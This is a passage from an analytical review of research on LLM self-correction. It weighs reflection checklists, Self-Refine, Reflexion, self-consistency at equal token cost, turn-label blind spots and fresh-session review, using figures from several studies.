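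To reduce drift, Lee and colleagues modified reinforcement learning to reward stretches of reasoning that led to a right answer and penalise those that led to a wrong one. Standard training penalises the whole response if the final answer is wrong, including any part that had reached the right answer. Across four mathematics tests, the modified training averaged 59.5%, compared with 58.1% for the same method without the change. On AIME 2025, however, it scored lower than the unmodified method, at 47.5% against 50.3%. Models may therefore learn more from rewards for useful corrections than they did from Kang and colleagues' worked examples, but the benefit so far is small and uneven.

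### How the prompt can push either way

The pilot's models almost never changed an answer, whereas GPT-3.5 changed half of its correct ones. The wording of the request may explain some of this difference. Each item on Huang's checklist has an easy, acceptable reply, such as "no contradictions", and the last item allows the model to continue. A prompt that tells the model to find the problems in its answer makes it easier to report a fault than to report none. If so, the checklist would lower both the fix rate and the break rate, while the request for problems would raise both. Either wording would help only if it improved the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate.

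*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) gives a reason to expect that prompts encouraging a model to change its answers will lower accuracy. It treats the extra changes as random, made only because the prompt called for them. If each question has *k* options, a random switch always makes a right answer wrong but corrects a wrong one with probability 1/(*k* − 1). On average, such switches lower accuracy whenever the model was already doing better than guessing. If a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, switching another 10% of its answers at random would lower its accuracy by 6 points.

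Jie Huang and colleagues compared three wordings of the request to check an answer. One told the model to assume that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, another asked it to find the problems if the answer was wrong, and the third asked it to verify the answer and explain. None raised accuracy. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, the request to verify lowered accuracy least in the first round, leaving it at 58%, compared with 43.5% for the wording that mentioned both possibilities. On CommonSenseQA the order reversed, with 24% for the request to verify and 37.5% for the other wording. Wording mattered to that model, but no version was consistently safer. For GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, the results differed by at most six of 200 questions.

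Zhang and colleagues compared the prompts "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." by measuring how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer at each of its internal layers. The two prompts produced very similar patterns. This suggests that the model processed the neutral-sounding question much like a statement that it had made a mistake. However, similar internal patterns don't guarantee that both prompts make the model abandon correct answers equally often.

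Mirzaei's results also hint that the prompt's wording matters. With Self-Refine, the model was told to point out any errors, and the score usually stayed the same. Reflexion with forced retries used a prompt that began with "Your answer may be wrong", and it scored below a single chain of thought in five of six settings and matched it in the sixth. However, the gaps were only one to six questions out of 150, and Reflexion also had the model solve the problem again instead of improving its existing solution.

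None of these experiments compares the effects of a neutral checklist and an error-implying prompt within a single continuous answer. A direct test would start both prompts from the same partly finished solutions, some right and some wrong, and record the fix rate and break rate for each.

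## The cost of extra tokens and cut-off outputs

A checklist that changes no answers still uses tokens, which the user pays for and which count toward the output limit. In Huang's pilot, reflection increased the amount of text the models generated by 30–60%, and 25% of the checklist runs with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct hit the limit.

### How a checklist uses up the limit

If the limit is 4,096 tokens and the checklist makes every output 30% longer, the model can finish only answers that would have taken at most about 3,150 tokens without the checklist. If the checklist adds 60%, the maximum falls to 2,560 tokens. In general, with a limit of *L* tokens and an overhead of *r*, the longest answer that fits is *L*/(1 + *r*), which is 77% of the limit at the low end of Huang's range and 62.5% at the high end.

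| Length without checklist | With 30% more | With 60% more | Fits in 4,096 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,600 | 3,200 | Yes |
| 2,800 | 3,640 | 4,480 | Only with 30% more |
| 3,500 | 4,550 | 5,600 | No |

The damage therefore depends on how long the answers would have been without the checks. The 2,000-token answer costs more but is still complete, while the 3,500-token answer is cut off before the end, where the result usually is. A higher limit would let the longer answer finish, but it wouldn't help a run stuck in a loop.

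The stock reflection checklist that Huang prints is about 240 characters long, or roughly 60 tokens. If the model wrote one every three steps, a 30-step solution would contain ten checklists, adding about 600 tokens. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged only 1.7 per run, or about 100 tokens. Those would lengthen a run by 30% only if the rest of it were about 340 tokens long, which seems too short for most of these tasks.

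Loops may explain much of the increase. If a normal run took 1,500 tokens and 14 of 60 runs looped until they reached 4,096, the average length would rise by about 40% even if the other 46 runs stayed at 1,500. Huang attributes the extra text to the structure of reflection but gives no separate figure for runs that didn't loop.

### Did truncation cost Llama correct answers?

At a 25% truncation rate, 15 of Llama's 60 checklist runs were cut off. Loops affected 14 of the 60 runs, and Huang describes loops as using up the whole output allowance. If all 14 did so, only one run hit the limit for another reason. Huang lists truncation and loops as separate causes of failure but doesn't report how many runs had both, so we can't attribute the 25% to a longer prompt format alone.

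A truncated run can still contain an answer. Huang recorded a final answer in 59 of Llama's 60 checklist runs (98%). If that count is accurate, at least 14 of the 15 truncated runs contained one.

That record is doubtful because the same measure found a final answer in only 8% of Llama's direct runs. In those runs, however, it missed answers that existed. Truncation could have cut off more than one answer only if the measure counted missing answers as present in the checklist runs. That might happen if the model wrote a label such as "Final answer" too early, but nothing in the paper shows that it did.

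The accuracy scores don't resolve the question either. On the three problem sets with a single right answer, Llama got two or three fewer problems right with the checklist than with plain ReAct, depending on which FinQA measure is used. Either the fifteen truncated runs or chance could easily explain a gap that small.

A later experiment by Huang gives a better idea of how much running out of tokens lowers accuracy. In one version of the harness, which had the model reason in many steps without a checklist, Qwen used up its token allowance on 170 of 300 problems. Huang then added a stopping rule and a vote among three samples, and the number fell to 38. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points according to one of the paper's tables and by 0.3 according to another. That is between 1 and 11 more correct answers, with 132 fewer runs hitting the limit, and the voting may account for some of the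 gain. Most of the runs that hit the limit would apparently have been wrong anyway.

Longer responses from reasoning models show a similar pattern. On hard mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it finished in under 2,000 tokens, but only 0.6% when it wrote 10,000 to 25,000. Difficulty probably explains much of this, because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors. But in two examples from AIME 2025, the model found the right answer partway through, moved away from it and then ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. In cases like these, stopping sooner would have helped more than a higher token limit.

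Llama's checklist runs were often cut off, probably mostly because the model was stuck in a loop, and there is no good evidence that the cut-offs prevented many correct answers. Huang could have checked this by reporting whether each run looped, whether it hit the token limit and whether its answer was right.

### What Self-Refine and Reflexion cost

Requesting the critique separately keeps it from taking up room in the answer's output, but uses far more tokens overall. Huang compared the main methods on 300 problems, averaging three runs with each of the two models from the pilot. The costs below assume $0.89 per million tokens.

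| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) | Cost per 100 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2,001 | 26.9 | $0.66 |
| ReAct | 4,087 | 26.5 | $1.37 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 8,361 | 27.2 | $2.74 |
| Reflexion, three attempts | 32,062 | 27.8 | $10.26 |

Self-Refine used four times as many tokens as direct answering and solved about one more problem in every 300, a gain of 0.3 percentage points. Reflexion used 16 times as many and solved about three more, a gain of 0.9 points. Each additional correct answer from Reflexion took about 3.3 million tokens and cost $3, while the average correct answer from direct answering cost less than a cent.

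The size of Reflexion's gain also depends on the scoring. With the pilot's scorer and one run per problem, Reflexion scored 19.2% and direct answering scored 15.0%. Most of that 4.2-point lead disappeared after Huang corrected the FinQA scoring and averaged three runs.

This comparison doesn't include the inline checklist. If the checklist added 30–60% to ReAct's total, it would use roughly 5,300 to 6,500 tokens per problem, about three times as many as direct answering.

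### Why equal cost is the fair test

Self-Refine with three rounds calls the model seven times, and extra attempts tend to raise accuracy on their own, so even a clear gain over direct answering wouldn't show that the critique itself had helped. The user could instead ask the same question seven times and keep the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. A fair test would compare critique with self-consistency using the same number of tokens.

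Junlin Wang and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and found that self-consistency often performed best, but they used only 100 questions per test and gave no margins of error. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with proper statistics, using Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The seven methods included Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion and a debate between copies of the model. None of the methods had access to the correct answers.

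To measure self-consistency across different numbers of tokens, Mirzaei had each model answer each question 16 times. A program then drew random samples of those answers, 200 for each of eight sample sizes from 1 to 16. For each sample, it recorded whether the most common answer was right and how many tokens the sampled answers had used in total. The averages form a curve of accuracy against tokens used, with straight lines between sample sizes.

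On GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% and used 1,374 tokens per question, including all its critiques. A single attempt used about 285 tokens, so the same number of tokens would allow between four and five attempts. The curve shows 92.3% at that token count, 3.6 points higher than Self-Refine.

No method reliably beat repeated sampling at equal cost in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did significantly worse, and the other 26 were inconclusive. The table gives the 18 comparisons for methods in which the model always inspects its own work. Forced Reflexion is a version of Reflexion that always retries. In best-of-eight, the model writes eight solutions and picks the one it considers most likely to be correct. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

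| Model size and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

All 18 differences are negative. The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern, because only two of the ten significant results remain significant after a stricter correction for 36 comparisons. Mirzaei also chose this grouping after seeing the data. In a grouping chosen in advance, which included debate instead of best-of-eight, all 16 differences were negative.

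Reflexion in its published form is not among the 18, because it retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. It scored slightly higher than repeated sampling with the smallest model, which never retried. With the 3-billion-parameter model, which did retry, it scored about 1.5 points lower on both tests, well within the margin of error.

### When the model picks among its own answers

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test because Mirzaei could take the same eight solutions and count which answer was most common, so the two methods differ only in how the final answer is chosen.

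| Model size and test | Model picks (%) | Most common answer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 |

Counting did better every time, by a significant margin with the two smaller models. This is partly because the smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three-quarters of the time.

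With the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty is too small to distinguish from zero. The penalty shrank mainly because larger models overruled the majority less often, rather than because they are better judges. On MATH-500, the smallest model's pick differed from the most common answer on 55 questions, the middle model's on 48 and the largest model's on 24. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the largest model's pick only a third of the time on MATH-500 and a fifth of the time on GSM8K.

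These last figures rest on few questions, since the largest model disagreed with the majority only eight times on GSM8K. A still larger model might judge better, but its choices would beat a majority vote only if it were right in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed.

### How far the equal-cost result reaches

The largest model in Mirzaei's study has about a tenth as many parameters as those in Huang's pilot, and all of them are far weaker than current commercial models. Huang's cost table covers models of the pilot's size, but it doesn't include self-consistency run at the same cost as Self-Refine or Reflexion. It is therefore unknown whether a vote among 16 direct answers would have beaten Reflexion with models of that size.

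Both of Mirzaei's tests also use mathematics questions, each with one checkable answer. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, so it can't choose between eight essays. For writing tasks, the realistic alternative to critique may be a single draft, and critique could well produce better results than that. Each method also used only one set of prompts, and none was an inline checklist.

Mirzaei's token totals favoured the critique methods because they included only the tokens a model writes, and a model that criticises its work must also read it again. Best-of-eight fell further behind in every setting when Mirzaei included its input tokens.

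Each response could be at most 1,024 tokens long. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, methods that rely on one response lost 10% or more of their answers to truncation. Methods that used several samples lost under 1%, because a vote can still produce an answer when only some of the attempts finish.

Mirzaei repeated the comparison using only questions where every method and every sample had produced a readable answer, which left 109 questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant, while best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind to a significant lead of 2.7 points. The finding that no method ever wins therefore depends partly on counting cut-off answers as wrong.

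Leaving those questions out inflates measured accuracy, because they tend to be the hard ones. An earlier technical fault shows how large the effect can be. The server rejected 151 requests because the prompt asking the model to choose among eight solutions was too long. For the smallest model, this left 78 of the 150 MATH-500 questions. Plain chain of thought scored 67.9% on those 78, compared with 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei found the fault and reran the missing questions.

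### What cutting reflection saves

If most reflection only confirms an answer, removing it should reduce token use with little loss of accuracy. In the eight reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied, 17% to 48% of all tokens came after the first stated answer.

To cut some of it, they trained two small classifiers and used them to control Qwen3-8B. One checks each new sentence for a possible answer. The other uses only the question to predict whether reflection is likely to correct a mistake. The program normally stops the reasoning at the first stated answer, but lets it continue to the third if the second classifier predicts that reflection will likely help.

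Across five mathematics tests, this reduced the number of tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. That drop of 2.9 percentage points means about a fifth more wrong answers. The results varied with difficulty. On MATH-500, the method used 37.6% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, while on the harder AIME 2025 it used 21.7% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 5 points.

Always stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. By adjusting the classifiers, Kang and colleagues could save 12% of tokens with a loss of 1 point, or 40.7% with a loss of about 8. Four early-stopped responses use about as many tokens as three full ones, and a vote among the four might recover some of the lost accuracy, though their experiment didn't test this.

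*Self-Verification Dilemma* separates rechecks, in which a model verifies a result it already has, from rethinks, in which it changes its strategy. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result, so the researchers tried to remove those and keep the rethinks.

They first collected 10,000 past rechecks, and GPT-5 labelled each one by whether it had found an error. When the model begins a new recheck, a program looks up the 30 most similar past rechecks. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model should move on. The table shows the average results on five mathematics tests for this method and for suppressing every recheck.

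| Model | Tokens saved, selective (%) | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved, all rechecks (%) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | +0.5 | 11.4 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.8 | −0.9 | 11.0 | −2.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.9 | +0.6 | 12.7 | −1.7 |

The paper's headline figure is a saving of up to 20.3%, which Lee and colleagues also cite. This best case came from suppressing every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective method saved 16.8% on the same test, and its typical saving was about half that. Suppressing every recheck lowered average accuracy for all three models, so a few of the rechecks were evidently useful.

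The wording of the inserted sentence mattered too. A firm statement that the result was fine, followed by an instruction to proceed, usually ended the recheck. A weaker "No need to check" sometimes caused a loop in which the model started checking again and triggered the same message. The researchers had to switch the detector off for three steps after each intervention to make these loops less likely.

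The savings of 8% to 19% that Liu and colleagues got by blocking hesitant uses of "wait" somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used different probability thresholds for different models and appear to have chosen them from the same test results. The 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became 1.8% longer with the lowest threshold and 17.2% shorter with the highest, which also reduced accuracy by 1.1 points.

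## Why a model misses errors in its own text

Huang traces the pilot's failures to a single design mistake: the prompt made the model "both thinker and auditor in the same generation stream". Every token of a reflection block depends on the reasoning it should question, so the check may be biased towards the existing answer from the start. If that is the whole problem, moving the check outside that stream should solve it.

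There are two other plausible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge or skill to recognise the error in any text. Or it may have the ability but rarely use it on its own text, because its training included almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

Suppose someone copies the theatre working, including its faulty formula, into a new conversation and asks the same model whether the working is right. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this test and for a second test that leaves the text in the original conversation.

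| Explanation | Same text in a new conversation | Text left in place, with a nudge to reconsider or training in self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stream | The model catches the error | The model still misses it |
| Inability | The model still misses it | The model still misses it |
| Lack of training | The model catches the error, because it has learned to correct other people | The model catches the error |

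Moving the text can't show whether the shared-stream explanation or the training explanation is right, because both predict that the model will catch the error once the text is moved. More than one explanation may be true, for different errors.

### The same error in a different turn

Chat models receive a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) used these labels to test whether models treat their own errors differently from a user's. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had just written it. The model then continued, and another language model judged whether the final answer was right. The figures below come from the revised version of the paper.

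The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second contains 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third contains 448 maths solutions with real mistakes that language models made.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's turn).

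For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.4% of the school maths problems when the error was in the user's turn, and 65.5% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%, meaning that it solved about a third fewer problems when the error appeared to be its own. A blind spot of zero would mean that the position of the error made no difference.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% over the three sets. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

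The models corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's turn, so inability can't explain this gap. The result also counts against the simplest version of the shared-stream explanation. In both cases, the wrong text is in the model's context and everything the model writes next depends on it, and the only difference is whether the text is labeled as the user's or the model's.

Results on the set of real mistakes were more mixed for the two models in Huang's pilot. Out of 100 such errors, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would reach the right answer about 61 times when the error was in the user's turn and 15 times when it was in the model's own turn. Moving the error to the user's turn would therefore correct most of Qwen's wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would reach the right answer only 36 times with the error in the user's turn and 25 times with it in its own, so moving the error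 would correct about 11 answers and leave 64 wrong.

However, nobody in this experiment asked the model to check its own answer. The model can end its reply after its own error, as it often did after a trivial wrong answer, but it has to write a response when the error is in the user's turn. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from stopping early, which a checklist would prevent by making the model continue.

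### What "Wait" and new training change

To test whether the models had the ability but weren't using it, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. The table shows how often, on average, the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Set of errors | Model's turn (%) | Model's turn plus "Wait" (%) | User's turn (%) |
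|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| School maths, planted mistakes | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Maths, real model mistakes | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

The error and the correction are still in one stream here, so sharing a stream doesn't prevent a model from correcting itself. On the set of real mistakes, "Wait" raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score to 46.0%, above the 35.9% it scored when the error was in the user's turn. Llama could therefore have fixed some of the errors it left uncorrected in the user's turn.

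The word "Wait" in the model's own text may do more than a five-point checklist in the prompt. The model can satisfy the checklist by writing a stock "no issues" block, as the audit showed, but in ordinary writing the words after "wait" usually raise a problem. No experiment has compared the two on the same errors, so this explanation is an inference.

The benchmark is also an easy test for "Wait" because every answer in it is wrong, so a word that made the model reconsider everything could only raise the score. On ordinary questions, "Wait" might make the model abandon right answers, as the prompt "Are you sure?" did in earlier experiments. Tsui's figures therefore measure only how often the model fixes wrong answers.

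Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In each of five data sets used to train models to follow requests, the median example contained no correction markers such as "Wait", "But" or "Hold on", and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two data sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 markers. Some of the difference is because reasoning traces are much longer, and words like "But" often have nothing to do with correcting a mistake.

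Tsui found stronger evidence by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. When mistakes were planted in its own turn, the trained model correctly answered 36.3% of the school maths problems, up from 1.9% before training. Fewer than 2% of the traces were about maths, so the model probably hadn't just learned more maths.

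The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the benefit of the training. On two of the three sets, the model did worse on errors in the user's turn than before training, which would shrink the blind spot even if self-correction hadn't improved. On school maths, for instance, its score on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But its gains on errors in its own turn were much larger than these losses.

The pilot also included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with further training on about 600,000 reasoning traces. With errors planted in its own turn, it correctly answered 91.6% of the school maths problems, compared with 27.5% for the original Llama model. Its blind spot on that set was about zero. These results favour the training explanation more clearly than any others in this section.

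In two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Tsui also compared the internal activity when an error was in the model's turn with the activity when the same error was in the user's. The average difference is a direction that seems to represent whose turn it is. Shifting Llama's activity along this direction, towards the user's turn, raised its school maths score from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large shift in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen's score rose from 19.0% to 31.4%.

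So the label itself has a causal effect on correction, at least in these two models. But it explains only part of the gap, because the scores were 65.2% and 89.5% when the error was actually in the user's turn. "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### Models rarely catch their own natural errors

Planted errors are useful because the model usually knows how to solve the problem, but a model's natural errors occur where its knowledge or skill has already failed. Tsui showed three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the errors they had made and left uncorrected. They caught only about 74 of 988, with rates from 4.3% to 10.8% depending on the model and the test.

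The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a new conversation would correct two-thirds of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and rechecking them all in a new conversation corrects 7.5% of the 40 wrong ones, or three answers. If rechecking also made more than three of the 60 right answers wrong, accuracy would fall.

This is the best evidence for inability, but it doesn't prove that the models couldn't fix the other 90% or so. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound, and Llama's result with "Wait" shows that a model may not correct an error in the user's turn even when it can. The tests also covered only small models. Larger ones might recognise more of their own errors, but they would also have avoided many of the easy errors.

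The difference between planted and natural errors may also explain why examples of correction helped Tsui's model but not the models Kang and colleagues trained. Kang's models were correcting their own mistakes, while Tsui's was correcting mistakes planted in problems it could often solve.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the practical version of the idea, in which the user asks the model to review its finished work in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, then had the same model review them under four conditions.

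The table gives the revised results. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

| Review | Material available to the reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
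| Same session, one review | Full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the finished piece | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | Full history and the earlier review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Review in a fresh session reliably beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). But it did not reliably beat a single review in the same session (*p* = 0.26), the comparison that matters most for the shared-stream explanation.

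The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that the fresh session significantly outperformed all three alternatives and ranked first in every run. When Song rechecked the records, the fresh session had ranked first in only one of the three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the model may not have produced them. With that run included, all three differences would still be significant, so the revised conclusion depends on excluding it.

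Language complicates the comparison too. The pieces were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the fresh session's score, because the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors.

A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), suggests another reason why the second review in the same session did badly. This time, all the reviews were in Korean, and each round took place in a new session. A single review had an F1 score of 0.376, under a more generous scoring program than before. Adding a second round lowered the score to between 0.263 and 0.303, depending on what information the second reviewer received.

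Second reviewers found a few more planted errors, but they also reported many more false findings. In the version where they also read the author's answers to their questions, true findings rose from 2.6 to 3.0 per piece, while false findings rose from 5.2 to 8.5. Asking for another review seems to encourage the model to report something, even in a new session, so the shared session may not be what made the second review worse in the original experiment.

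The lowest score, 0.263, came from two entirely independent reviews, but the scoring exaggerated the drop. Song pooled the findings from both rounds and counted duplicates against precision, so the score fell when the second review found the same real error as the first. Without that penalty, the score would be about 0.06 below that of a single review, instead of 0.11.

Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that a shared stream is the main obstacle. But the original study used only 30 pieces and one model, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for fresh sessions.

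### Judging the same text as its own or a stranger's

A model may also overrate its own work even when it catches some of the errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 when the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, 0.92 when the model wrote the patch and rated it in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did both in the same turn. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly therefore rose from about 1% in a new conversation to 8% in a later turn and 11% in the same turn.

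The drop can't be due to the model being unable to judge the patches, because its ratings were nearly perfect in a new conversation. The shared-stream and training explanations both fit. An AUROC of 0.99 also suggests that the failing patches were easy to spot, so moving the text might help less with subtler bugs.

The bias was stronger for bad code. GPT-5 rated its own failing patches higher than Claude Sonnet 4 rated them, while the two models differed less on the patches that worked. This comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so it isolates the bias less well than the AUROC results do. If the pattern holds, self-ratings are least reliable when the code is wrong, which is when users most need a warning.

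Telling the model outright that it had written the patch had little effect. The patch's place in the conversation mattered more, which agrees with Tsui's finding about turn labels.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found the opposite about explicit labels. Language models scored selections on four qualities, including originality. Only some selections were the judge's own, but the researchers labelled each one as the judge's or another source's regardless of its true source. Identical selections scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. The true source made almost no difference. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on the true source, and those labelled as another source's averaged 4.50 or 4.48.

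The type of task may explain the disagreement. Originality is partly a matter of taste, so a label can influence its score more than it can for code that either works or fails. Both studies show that a model can judge identical text differently depending on how a prompt presents it, but the label study doesn't show whether the model would miss a specific mistake.

### Errors that breed more errors

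Text already in the context can cause new errors as well as make old ones harder to notice. In the word-and-number addition task, accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. Sinha and colleagues considered whether this happened because the model struggles with any long context or because it imitates the mistakes in its earlier answers.

The researchers' experiment with edited chat histories can separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so length alone can't explain why accuracy fell as the researchers added wrong answers. They scored only whether the model updated the running total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the drop reflects new mistakes.

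A model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. This favours the shared-stream explanation, as does another test in which the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google. Accuracy improved as they kept fewer turns. Removing earlier turns suits the addition task because each turn needs only the previous total, but many real tasks depend on information from much earlier.

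The Qwen3 reasoning models did not show the effect. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or they may be protected because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. Their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers, so they may have avoided the errors by ignoring them, without recognising them as errors.

The researchers also told models to re-check the running total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. With chain of thought, Gemma3 models improved at first, which shows that asking a model to check its work can help within the same conversation. But the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. In those cases the check failed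 for the same reason as the original work, which fits the inability explanation.

It is harder to say how much this matters in ordinary use. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled this effect, depending on the set. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress, but both behaviors can have other causes.

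### A different model as the checker

If the shared stream were the main problem, a different model that had never seen the reasoning should be a much better checker. Huang tested this in a larger experiment, which ran 24 versions of prompt-level checking with the pilot's two models on 300 problems. A checking step marked each answer correct or incorrect, and in several versions the model then revised the answers marked incorrect. One version used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and showed it only the problem and the answer.

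The paper reports "false-positive rates", which its abstract describes as how often a wrong answer was accepted. These rates ranged from 76% to 98%. The table shows six of the nine types of checker.

| Checker | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own verbal check | 76 | 90 |
| Running code | 79 | 91 |
| Fixed rules about format | 87 | 84 |
| Fixed rules used to filter samples | 98 | 86 |
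| Correct answer plus fixed rules | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 90 |

GPT-4o-mini was no better at rejecting wrong answers than the models that wrote them. This is only weak evidence against the shared-stream explanation and for the view that models lack the ability to spot the errors, because GPT-4o-mini averaged just 26% when it answered the problems itself, excluding SWE-bench.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. They are a share of wrong answers according to the abstract but a share of problems according to the appendix, and the table's caption gives no denominator. They could also be the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

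The models scored 17% to 22% in these runs, so about 240 of the 300 answers were wrong. If a checker accepted every answer, 80% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Even if it accepted all 60 right answers and rejected half of the wrong ones, 120 of the 180 answers it accepted, or 67%, would be wrong. On this reading, the high figures mostly reflect how difficult the problems were.

In the version that ran code, Llama revised only 9 of the 300 answers. If the checker looked at every answer and every rejection led to a revision, it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers. The table gives 79%, which is close to the share of accepted answers that would be wrong. This favours the less damning reading of the table, though not conclusively, because the program may have skipped the check on some problems.

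The scoring also raises the figures, because Huang counts any answer that doesn't get full marks as wrong. On QASPER, where the score depends on how many words match the reference answer, a good answer worded differently would count as a false acceptance. The pilot's scoring problems with SWE-bench and FinQA probably apply here too. Together with QASPER, these sets make up half of the tasks.

The strangest result is the 87% for the version in which, according to Huang, the checker was shown the correct answer. A checker that compared each answer with the key should accept almost no wrong ones. That version also used the format rules, which scored 87% and 84% on their own, so the rules may have decided the verdict. If they didn't, the metric must be measuring something else. Either way, the claim that checkers accept at least 76% of wrong answers is uncertain.

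Final accuracy is easier to interpret. Llama scored 17.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and 19.3% with the best version of its own verbal check. Qwen scored 17.3% and 21.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that an independent checker helped.

Flagging an answer also rarely led to a correct one. About 85 of 587 revisions (14%) ended with a correct answer across all five versions and both models. The paper's text gives a success rate of 5% to 16%, but the rates in its table of the five versions range from 10.9% to 44.4%. The two highest rates, 44.4% and 22.2%, are each based on only nine revisions.

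This supports the inability explanation, because the model usually didn't correct its error even when warned that something was wrong. The 14% may overstate how often it did, since a checker sometimes flags a correct answer, and the count would include any such answer that was still correct after the revision.

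## When self-checking works

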